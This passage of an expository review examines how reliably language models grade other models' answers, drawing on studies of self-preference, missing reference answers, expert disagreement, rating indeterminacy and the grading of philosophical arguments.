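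GPT-6 Astra, the judge, had also generated all 72 ideas. The six systems differed in how they prompted it and what literature they supplied. Correlation doesn't change when every score rises by the same amount, so the comparison with experts can't show whether Astra gives its own ideas higher marks than another model's.

The study's main results offer weak evidence that Astra favors its own ideas. They include scores from a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, though the researchers didn't compare Opus with the experts. For the multi-agent version of InsightPro, Astra rated the importance of its own ideas 0.92 points higher than Opus did on a 5-point scale. For ideas from four other models, the gap was 0.64 to 0.74. That fits a mild self-preference, but the pattern doesn't hold for novelty, where the gap was largest for ideas from GLM-5.3-Flash.

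Stronger models were better judges of these ideas. Of the five judges tested, Qwen3.8-27B had the lowest correlation with the experts, 0.43. But the same model, with its reasoning mode off, scored highest of the nine set-ups on the Japanese medical rubrics, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. The fields and measures differ, so the contrast is only suggestive. A possible explanation is that applying a detailed rubric mostly takes careful reading, which a small model can do, while judging an idea without a rubric takes knowledge of the field.

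Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other on only one dimension, soundness, which is whether an idea's central argument holds up. The experts also agreed with each other least on this dimension. Another experiment suggests that the judges' soundness scores depend partly on presentation. When the researchers expanded short idea summaries into detailed plans while keeping the core idea fixed, the average soundness score for the multi-agent version rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while its scores for contribution and importance didn't rise. Some of the added detail may have strengthened the arguments. But if an answer can gain soundness points by describing the same idea in more detail, agreement with experts on a sample of ideas is not enough to show that the judge is checking the reasoning.

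## The case that judges cannot grade what they cannot answer

Suppose the invented PSA answer had said that screening prevents one death for every 156 men invited, instead of one for every 456. It would read just as well and seem just as balanced. A judge can mark the number wrong only if it knows the European trial or has the right figure in its prompt. Otherwise, it can only assess whether the answer is clear, covers the expected topics and sounds confident. Language models are good at writing answers that do all three, whether or not the facts are right.

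Sceptics argue that a judge needs either the relevant knowledge or an external standard, such as a reference answer, and that without one its grades mostly reflect presentation. This view is compatible with the good results on HealthBench and PRBench, because experts had already written much of the specialist knowledge into the rubrics. The disagreement is about how well a judge can grade without such rubrics.

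### Questions the judge got wrong

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested the argument by checking whether each judge could answer the questions it was grading. For the study, financial professionals wrote BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions with long reference answers. Each question-and-answer pair took about an hour to write and check.

In one question, a business leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, and the task is to work out what its 2023 accounts should show. It pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 the following March and another $9,000 the March after that. Spread evenly over the lease, the $21,000 total comes to $10,500 a year, so the nine months in 2023 cost $7,875. The business has paid only $3,000 of this, so it must also record the remaining $4,875 as an expense it still owes. An answer that reported only the $3,000 payment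 could easily look right to a judge that didn't know the rule.

Six models answered these questions and 40 maths and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench, producing 1,200 responses in total. Three people graded each response and marked it wrong if it contained any error. The researchers then dropped the 14% of cases that had no clear verdict.

Five of the six models also served as judges. The table shows Cohen's kappa between three of these judges and the experts on a pairwise test, where each pair had one right response and one wrong one.

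| Judge | Did it answer the question correctly itself? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference answer, all three judges graded far worse on questions they had answered incorrectly, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. When GPT-4o wrote its own reference first, its grading improved on questions it could answer correctly and got worse on the rest, because it was comparing both responses with a wrong answer.

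An expert's reference raised GPT-4o's kappa to 0.83 on the questions it got wrong, so the judge could grade them once it had the answer. The reference couldn't have raised agreement that far if the experts' grades on those questions had been unreliable, which counts against the objection that these questions are harder for anyone to grade.

The pairwise test also makes the judges look better than they would in ordinary use, where nobody guarantees that one of two answers is right. When GPT-4o graded one response at a time without a reference, its kappa was only 0.46 even on questions it had answered correctly, and 0.16 on the others.

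A reference written by a model can also help judges if a person has checked it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges had an overall kappa of 0.69 when given expert-written references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answers, which people had checked. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a reference that contained a deliberate error. An expert can therefore save time by checking a model's answer instead of writing one, but skipping the check is risky. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

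These results apply most clearly to questions with one right answer, because the researchers wrote BFF-Bench's questions that way and removed the cases on which the graders disagreed. For a contested question, it isn't clear what it would mean for the judge to get it right.

### What judges notice instead

For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group compared pairs of answers to 25 questions in its own field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time, while the dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 60% and 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points in each field, the equivalent of one question in 25.

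The experts' written reasons are more informative than these rough percentages. The experts objected to inaccurate or harmful advice that GPT-4 had overlooked. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts often preferred short answers that wouldn't overwhelm a client.

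The researchers then gave the same pairs to lay people, and GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields. This would be expected if a judge without specialist knowledge responds to roughly the same things a lay reader notices. Szymanski and colleagues instead suggest that the agreement arises because developers train models largely on lay people's preferences. If so, a judge might be able to identify an answer as wrong and still pick it because people tend to like answers of that kind. The study can't separate the two explanations, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

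A Polish study, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger gap. Three models took the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment in an invented case and need 50 out of 100 points to pass. The real examining committee and GPT-4o both marked the models' work, and GPT-4o had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

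| Candidate and grader | Legal provisions (30) | Factual analysis (30) | Language (10) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, committee | 0 | 5 | 7 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1, model judge | 28 | 27 | 8 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, committee | 0 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, model judge | 28 | 27 | 8 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, committee | 0 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6, model judge | 28 | 25 | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed all three candidates, while the model judge passed them comfortably. The two graders roughly agreed on language for the two stronger candidates but disagreed widely on law. Claude had cited articles that don't exist, and GPT-4.1 had raised a legal problem that wasn't in the case. The polished writing also misled the committee, at least briefly, as its first impression was that the judgments looked legally valid.

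This result only partly supports the argument that judges cannot grade what they cannot answer. GPT-4o was given the correct analysis, which according to Krumdick and colleagues should have solved most of the problem. Some of the faults also took no legal knowledge to find. Bielik's judgment was dated earlier than the appeal it was deciding, and the committee gave it 1 point out of 20 for construction, while GPT-4o gave it 15.

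The breadth of the criteria may partly explain why the reference didn't help. GPT-4o had to award up to 30 points for using "existing, necessary and applicable" law, whereas a PRBench criterion covers one specific point. The study used only three answers and one outdated judge, so it shows that a reference can fail to help, but not how often.

### Thousands of scientists

For some tasks, such as judging new hypotheses, nobody can write a reference answer. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted the central puzzle from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had 26 models propose hypotheses. They then asked the scientists who wrote each preprint to rate five of the hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. The 5,259 scientists whose responses were usable supplied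 25,139 sets of ratings.

Three model judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, rated the hypotheses on the same scales. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any scale. The judges rated almost every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists marked weak ones harshly. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web, did best. That fits the view that judges lack knowledge, though searching didn't help much.

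When Bao and colleagues used the judges' scores to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher, the predictions were right for only 30% to 55% of pairs, partly because the judges often gave both hypotheses similar scores. The judges did better when asked to compare the two directly, matching the scientist on 53% to 61% of pairs. But swapping the order of the hypotheses, or asking which was worse instead of which was better, could change their verdict.

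Two of the judges also rated hypotheses that the scientists had proposed in their papers. Both judges scored the models' hypotheses higher on novelty, DeepSeek R1 by 7.30 to 6.20 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 6.67 to 4.36. Scores for feasibility and probability did not differ significantly. The judges may have been right about novelty, but the scientists' ratings can't settle this because they covered only the models' hypotheses. However, Gemini's gap was about twice as large as DeepSeek's, so a benchmark comparing human and AI ideas could give quite different results depending on its judge.

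The weak agreement may be only partly the judges' fault. Scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more probable and more feasible but less novel, so their ratings partly reflect their own views. For a human comparison, the researchers used peer reviews of 26,731 conference submissions and found that two reviewers preferred the same paper 61% of the time. The best model judge also reached 61% on novelty and on probability, but it would be generous to say that it matched a human reviewer, because choosing between papers is a different task from choosing between hypotheses about one's own work. Better agreement was also possible, since a small model that the researchers trained on the ratings predicted the scientists' preferences more accurately.

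In contrast, IdeaScientist and InsightPro found that newer judges roughly matched experts. Better judges may explain some of the difference, but those studies were far smaller, and IdeaScientist's judges had to match something easier than one author's opinion.

### Can checking be easier than answering?

People can often follow a proof they couldn't have found. If the same is true of models, a judge might reliably grade answers it couldn't have written. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this in reasoning tasks. A model solving a problem has to find a whole chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion, while a model checking a solution only has to decide whether each deduction holds.

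*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested this on difficult mathematics by having three models check their own solutions step by step. On all but a few problems, each model classified a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when solving. But if only 30% of the steps in a solution are right, a checker that rejects every step without reading it will be correct 70% of the time. A checking rate above the solving rate is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't prove that a model can check the hardest problems well.

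The advantage of checking answers over generating them is less certain for facts, which a judge can't work out from the text. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses earlier research that found no such advantage on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. It also discusses research on tasks where models were better at generating answers than checking them. It argues that neither finding rules out an advantage for factual knowledge in general.

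The PSA answer requires both kinds of checking. A judge can calculate that one death in 456 is about 2.2 per 1,000, and can check whether the advice follows from the benefits and harms described. It can't work out that the trial's figure was 456, but it might recognise 156 as wrong even if it wouldn't have recalled the right number unprompted.

Omissions are harder to detect. If the answer never mentioned harmless cancers, every sentence in it could still be true. To notice the gap, the judge would have to come up with the missing point, which is a large part of answering the question. Long answers to specialist questions can fail this way more easily than proofs, because a missing consideration doesn't visibly break the argument.

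### Do stronger judges solve the problem?

The worst results above come from models that are now old. GPT-4o answered only 68% of BFF-Bench correctly, and a current model would presumably do much better and have fewer gaps as a judge. The problem should therefore shrink on a fixed set of questions as judges improve.

However, developers replace easy benchmark questions with harder ones, and the answers that most need checking are those near the limit of what the best models can do. A judge of similar ability is likely to struggle with the same questions. It may also share the candidate's misconceptions, especially if the two are the same model. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed wrong answers more often when the answers were their own.

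*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a small programming test in which a leading model that usually failed a task praised a bug of the kind that appeared in its own solutions, while a smaller, cheaper model that could solve the task did not. The test is far too small to show how common this is, but it suggests a simple precaution. Before using a judge, one can test it on a sample of the questions, scoring its attempts against answers it hasn't seen.

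Adding judges won't necessarily help. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit, and points out that averaging several judges can't remove an error they share. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes letting a judge rely on memory only when it is confident, and otherwise having it look for evidence or decline to grade. On factual questions, adding retrieval let the judge grade substantially more answers while keeping its error rate under control. A search would quickly settle the PSA figure, but not whether the benefit is worth the harms.

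Three legal studies from 2026 suggest that a good reference answer can make up for much of a judge's inability to answer the question itself. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge given the official answers agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers to questions about statutes. Its errors were mostly the opposite of those in the Polish exam. It failed an answer that the raters had accepted in 10.8% of all cases, and passed one that they had rejected in only 0.9%. The raters also had the official answers, so they didn't need specialist legal training.

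In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini graded solutions to exam cases in German law, using expert solutions and a detailed rubric. On 45 solutions, its marks correlated with those of human graders at 0.76. It could also rank other systems above itself. Across the 15 cases in that part of the benchmark, without knowing who had written the solutions, it gave its own an average of 58.6 out of 100 and those of the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 an average of 69.3. Two of the six judges tested passed Calderon and colleagues' test for replacing human graders, but the test used human-written solutions, and a benchmark for AI systems mostly has to grade solutions written by models.

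*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) separates answering from grading most clearly. Eight models answered three essay questions in the style of the Thai bar exam and averaged 13.1 out of 30, below the usual pass mark of 15. The same eight and 18 other models then graded 15 essays alongside three trained examiners, and every grader had the official rules and a reference answer. All 29 graders gave similar marks on ten of the essays. Models that had done badly in the exam were no worse at matching the majority of the examiners, and if anything were better.

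The other five essays answered a question that the rules didn't fully cover. The three examiners disagreed about answers that reached the right conclusion without citing a decisive section of the code. Two gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 model judges, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none consistently matched the third examiner. The examiners had written the questions and reference answers themselves, so ignorance of the law can't explain their disagreement.

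## The case against expert agreement as the test

Most of the model judges agreed with the majority of the Thai bar examiners on the disputed essays. That counts as doing well by the usual test, but the grades don't show that the majority was right. If both readings of the marking rules are defensible, a judge that agrees with an examiner has only applied the same reading.

Some researchers conclude that agreement with an expert's grade can't show that a judge is valid on contested questions. They accept that experts can expose a bad judge, such as one that passes an answer every physician would fail. But when an answer is less clear-cut, a single recorded grade doesn't show whether the expert would also have accepted a different grade.

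### One grade or every defensible grade

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater could reasonably give the same item more than one rating. This can happen because context is missing or because the property being rated, such as "helpful" or "toxic", isn't fully defined. Indeterminacy is different from disagreement. Two physicians may agree that either a pass or a fail is defensible, and still record different grades because each had to pick one.

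Most checks of model judges use this kind of forced choice. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters instead for a response set, meaning every rating they consider reasonable. With pass/fail grades, a response set can be pass only, fail only, or both.

Suppose ten physicians grade the hedged PSA answer. Four think only a pass is defensible, three think only a fail is, and three would accept either. If each must give one grade, and the last three all choose a pass, the record shows seven passes and three fails. A researcher could combine the physicians' views in four ways:

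| What each physician supplies | How the researcher combines it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One grade | Majority | Pass |
| One grade | Share choosing each grade | Pass 70%, fail 30% |
| All defensible grades | Share accepting each grade | Pass 70%, fail 60% |
| All defensible grades | Keep any grade that at least half accept | Both pass and fail |

The first method is the most common, and it counts a judge as wrong if it fails the answer, even though six of the ten physicians would accept a fail.

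Collecting more forced-choice grades wouldn't fix this. Seven passes and three fails could also come from seven physicians who would accept only a pass and three who would accept only a fail, which would be a much stronger disagreement. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, nobody can infer response sets (the grades each rater considers reasonable) from forced choices unless the task is "fully specified", with a separate option for every response set. For pass/fail grades, adding a third option, "either", is enough if raters are told to use it when both grades are reasonable.

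### How the usual metrics can pick the wrong judge

In an invented example, physicians check 100 medical answers for misleading advice. They all agree that 10 are clearly misleading, 60 are clearly fine, and 30 could reasonably go either way. When they must choose, they mark those 30 as fine. Judge A sorts the answers into the same three groups, but marks the 30 doubtful ones as misleading when it must choose. Judge B treats the 30 doubtful answers as clearly fine.

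| | Physicians | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers marked misleading under forced choice | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Raw agreement with physicians' forced choices | – | 70% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | – | 0.29 | 1 |
| Answers for which "misleading" is in the response set | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Agreement with physicians' response sets | – | 100% | 70% |

A hospital that wanted to hold back every answer that could reasonably be called misleading should choose A, because B would let 30 of them through. The usual metrics nevertheless make B look perfect and A look poor.

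Guerdan and colleagues looked for the same effect in 11 rating tasks, on properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, with nine commercial models as judges. They measured how well each judge would perform in practical uses, such as deciding which texts to suppress or estimating how many have a given property. Judges selected by standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than those selected by comparing response sets. In an earlier version with eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on toxicity under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh, although Mistral Small was the best judge by the response-set standard.

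These numbers depend on an assumption about human raters. The existing datasets contained only their forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets. They varied how often a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, within the range they had measured in the models. When rating the fluency of summaries, models that answered "not fluent" would also have accepted "fluent" between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. We don't know where human raters fall in that range, so the 31% is only an estimate of how bad the problem could get.

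The remedy takes fairly little work, since collecting both kinds of rating for just 100 items recovered most of the benefit. Even with forced choices alone, comparing the full distribution of human grades with the judge's usually worked better than comparing single labels. But the method requires a fixed list of options, so it doesn't directly cover scores on a continuous scale.

### What divides the HealthBench physicians

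HealthBench used forced choice too, since its physicians could mark a criterion only as met or not met. Borgohain and Mariathas studied those grades and found that differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. A few unusually harsh or lenient physicians therefore can't explain much of the disagreement, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

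The 81.8% is a share of the variation in grades, not the share of disagreement that nobody can explain. The statistical model had no term for the individual case, so the figure includes variation from some answers meeting a criterion and others not.

A rough calculation separates disagreement within a case from differences between cases. Two physicians grading the same case differ about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no grades, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11, compared with a total variance of 0.18. So disagreement over the same case accounts for about 60% of the variation in grades, and differences between cases on which physicians agree account for roughly 23 of the 81.8 percentage points. The disagreement between physicians is still large, equivalent to a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.4.

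Disagreement was most common on borderline answers. Physicians disagreed on 38.5% of cases in the group with the lowest pass rates (below one half), but on only 1.9% of cases where nearly all grades were passes. Part of this pattern arises because the same grades determine both the pass rate and the disagreement. When the researchers estimated quality from other grades, the pattern remained but explained only about 3% of the variation. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a similar pattern in pathology, where concordance on breast biopsies was 75% overall but 48% for borderline abnormal cells.

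If experts mostly agree on easy cases, a judge can match them well overall and still be poor on the cases where its judgement matters most. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports an example from grammar. Each item in the BLiMP benchmark is a pair of sentences, one labelled acceptable, but native speakers don't support the label for 5.5% of the pairs. Model judges matched the native speakers' majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. Yet the models found only 9% to 20% of the unsupported labels, while a single person found 47%.

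### Does ambiguity explain disagreement?

Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether medical ambiguity explained the physicians' disagreement, using labels that physicians had assigned in a separate exercise. Missing or unclear information more than doubled the odds of a split (odds ratio 2.55), while genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.01). A second set of labels showed a similar pattern, with physicians splitting on 35.3% of cases that lacked enough context and 25.8% of those that had enough.

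The claim that ambiguity explains disagreement is therefore wrong if "ambiguity" means uncertainty in the medicine. The 95% confidence interval, 0.82 to 1.25, is consistent with a small effect but not with one as large as that of missing context. If "ambiguity" means that the question is unclear, the claim is partly right, as Guerdan and colleagues would predict, but missing information explains little of the variation. Vague criteria don't explain the rest. Criteria that call for a value judgement did produce more disagreement, but the wording and length measures together explained about 1% of the variation.

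The remaining disagreement has two possible causes, which call for opposite approaches to testing judges. If physicians would often accept either grade, researchers should collect response sets. If a physician might grade the same answer differently next week, much of the disagreement is noise, and averaging more grades makes sense. In a pathology study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined slides with borderline abnormal cells repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so researchers can't use the HealthBench data to tell which explanation is right. The labels also describe whole questions, while physicians may disagree about how one sentence in an answer relates to one criterion.

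### What a third expert would score

Even if expert agreement is the right test, many studies apply it in a way that favors the judge. They compare the judge's scores with the experts' average, but compare the experts' scores with one another, as the IdeaScientist study does. The average is easier to match than a single expert's score.

The size of this advantage is easy to calculate. Suppose two experts' scores each have a variance of 1 and correlate at *r*. Their average has a variance of (1 + *r*)/2. A third expert who is interchangeable with the first two has a covariance of *r* with each of them, and therefore also with their average. Dividing by the standard deviation of the average gives the third expert's correlation with it:

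*r* / √((1 + *r*)/2)

Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between the two IdeaScientist experts, so the formula gives 0.56/0.883, or about 0.63. The three best model judges scored lower, at 0.51 to 0.59. Applied in reverse, the formula gives these judges an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.52 with the individual experts, compared with 0.56 between the experts themselves. With only 50 proposals, the gap could be due to chance, but the results don't show that the judges matched the experts.

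The table gives the expected correlations for other levels of expert agreement. The "ideal judge" measures exactly what the experts' scores have in common and adds no error of its own.

| Correlation between two experts | Another expert against the average of two | Another expert against the average of three | Ideal judge against the average of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
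| 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The last column matters because researchers sometimes treat the correlation between experts as the highest that any judge could achieve. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) reports an automated novelty score that correlated at 0.37 with averaged expert ratings. Pairs of experts correlated with each other about equally well, so the paper describes 0.37 as close to the practical upper bound. Disagreement between experts does limit the correlation a judge can achieve, but the limit is much higher than the paper suggests. With two ratings per idea, another expert would correlate with the average at about 0.45, and an ideal judge at 0.73.

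*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) similarly compares a judge's correlation with the average rating of three PhD students against the average correlation between pairs of students. Averaging three people's ratings makes the target even easier to match, and the students rated only 20 ideas.

Some automated judges agree with experts about as closely as experts agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared its judges with each of five experts separately and found kappas of 0.66 to 0.88. Kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.91 across the three qualities the study graded.

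The third-expert calculation assumes that the experts are equally good and make independent errors. If they share a mistake, their scores will share it too, and the ideal judge in the table would reproduce it.

### Agreement and validity

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of this criticism using measurement theory, which social scientists developed to check whether a test measures what it is supposed to. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives consistent results, and valid if those results reflect the intended concept. If two physicians had both learned the older figure for deaths prevented by PSA screening, they might both mark the newer one wrong, and their grades would be reliable but not valid.

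Researchers usually defend a model judge by showing convergent validity, meaning that its scores correlate with an established measure of the same thing, normally a set of human grades. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that those grades are often too poorly defined to serve as that measure.

The main example is SummEval, a set of human-graded news summaries that many researchers use to test automated judges. The human graders compared five summaries at a time and scored each one's fluency from 1 to 5, following a short definition. In three later studies, the judges had different instructions. One study used its own definition and a scale from 1 to 3. Another repeated the original definition but confused poor fluency with "disfluency", a term for interruptions in speech, and also tried a scale from 1 to 100. The third gave no definition. A high correlation with the human scores would be hard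 to interpret in any of these studies, because the judge and the human graders weren't doing the same task.

A judge may also confuse separate qualities, a failure of discriminant validity. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that models mix up fluency and relevance, and apply their own definition of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. A judge with this fault might give the PSA answer extra points for accuracy because it is well organised. If most well-organised answers in the sample are also accurate, the judge's agreement with experts would still look good.

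Agreement between several model judges has the same weakness. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician on a sample of 50 answers. GPT-5.5 alone had a kappa of 0.26 with that clinician. Passing an answer only if all four judges approved it raised kappa to 0.56 and roughly halved the number of answers that passed despite the clinician's objection. Both kappas are very uncertain because the sample is so small. The stricter clinician may also have been too strict, which no agreement statistic can show. Choosing which clinician to use as the standard is partly a decision about how much risk to accept.

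Chehbouni and colleagues support their argument with examples, so they don't show how often weak human grades lead to the wrong conclusion about a judge. Their criticism also applies more to broad qualities such as fluency than to the narrow criteria in PRBench, which leave little doubt about what a grade measures.

### Why a benchmark still needs a fixed standard

One reply is that a benchmark has to apply a fixed standard, even if others would be defensible. In the invented example, response sets show that 10 of the 100 medical answers are clearly misleading and another 30 could be. Anyone reporting the system's error rate must still choose between 10% and 40%, or report the range. If two developers resolve the doubtful answers differently, nobody can compare their results.

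The critics mostly accept the need for a fixed standard. Guerdan and colleagues' first recommendation is to tell raters how to handle answers that deserve more than one grade. When that isn't possible, they recommend that whoever uses the judge decide how many raters must find a label reasonable before it counts. Chehbouni and colleagues also call for shared definitions and methods. They object to leaving the standard unstated and then treating agreement with it as proof of validity.

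For the PSA question, a benchmark could state that an answer passes only if it follows the American Cancer Society's 2026 guideline. To see how much the dispute matters, a developer could then grade the same answers under the UK committee's recommendation. If the same model wins both times, the dispute doesn't affect the choice of model. If the winner changes, it does, and reporting only one ranking would hide that.

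One could also check grades against outcomes instead of opinions, which tests what measurement theorists call predictive validity. This is sometimes possible for research ideas, because someone can run the experiment. But Liu and colleagues point out in the IdeaScientist paper that this is expensive, and that the results depend on the skill of the people who carry out the idea as well as its quality. For PSA screening, outcomes take decades to appear, and even they wouldn't settle how to weigh the benefit against the harms.

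A judge that disagrees with people on individual answers may still be good enough for a rough comparison of models. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five models explain in one sentence what a speaker meant in excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Ratings from the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broadly agreed with human ratings in comparisons of whole models but diverged from them on individual excerpts, especially when the speaker's meaning wasn't literal. Han and colleagues recommend using such judges to screen out weak models but not to replace human judgement. That seems reasonable, though people rated only 12 responses from each model, too few to show how often screening would reject a good model.

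## The case for grading arguments instead of conclusions

Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Philosophers have never settled whether it is true, so no benchmark can be used to mark an answer to that question right or wrong. But philosophers on both sides can often tell a serious objection to the theory from a confused one. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) therefore propose grading arguments instead of conclusions.

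They call a question conceptual if nobody knows the right answer or has an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. The PSA question is partly conceptual, since trial data alone can't settle how to weigh the benefit against the harms.

Cooper and colleagues give an example in which Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob objects. Bob might point to the trolley problem, where people's intuitions about an act seem to depend on more than its consequences, or he might say that the theory has problems if the amount of well-being is infinite. Someone with no settled view on utilitarianism can still judge that the trolley objection is more central and that the infinity objection is easier to make rigorous. That person can also see that infinity hardly matters if Alice limited her claim to finite cases. They can judge this only because Bob is answering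 a stated position, which is why Cooper and colleagues think arguments are easiest to grade in context.

They admit that this is hard to justify in theory. Their evidence is that few big philosophical debates have ended, yet both sides accept many of the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach those arguments. They also assume that grading arguments helps people reach better conclusions, which their experiments don't test.

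### How LMCA works

Each item in the resulting dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), pairs a position text with a critique of it. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, which announced an early version, describes positions ranging from one line to essays of many pages. The subjects include ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Researchers rate each critique by hand from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. A model judge then rates the same critique and is scored on how well its ratings match the researchers' ratings.

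The 2025 paper covers 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings. By August 2026, the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. Language models wrote about half of the critiques in the earlier version. The researchers picked many of these because their best model judges disagreed about them, so the dataset contains more hard cases than a random sample would.

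One argument is meant to show that a statement about what ought to be can follow from statements about what is, which many philosophers deny. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique in the dataset is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes and would be true even if Bertie had no such duty. The table shows how three experts and Claude Opus 4 rated the critique.

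| Dimension | What it measures | Experts | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0, 0, 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0.20, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
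| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 |

Opus 4's judgments matched the experts' except on whether the critique was right. Its written reasoning described the premise as "grammatically descriptive" but then said it "smuggles in normative content", and called this a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion after little reasoning.

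Another critique targets the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, which is a claim about what ought to be. The same three experts gave this critique 0.95 to 1 overall. A defender of the argument could insist that a statement about which beliefs are true is purely descriptive, so even these near-perfect ratings depend on a philosophical judgement that all three experts shared.

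### Why strength and centrality are multiplied

Centrality measures how much of the position depends on the claims under attack, and strength measures how far the critique refutes them. Their product estimates how much a reader who found the position convincing should lower their confidence. If the product is 0.25, a fully convinced reader should drop to 75% confidence.

Experts can agree on the product of centrality and strength but disagree on the two numbers. Suppose a critique says that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails some criterion. Approval voting does fail the criterion, but the criterion isn't very important. One rater might take the critique as an attack on the whole case for approval voting and give it 1 for centrality and 0.2 for strength. Another might take it as an attack on the minor claim that approval voting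 meets the criterion and give it 0.2 for centrality and 1 for strength, which gives the same product of 0.2. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so common that they never score a judge on either number alone.

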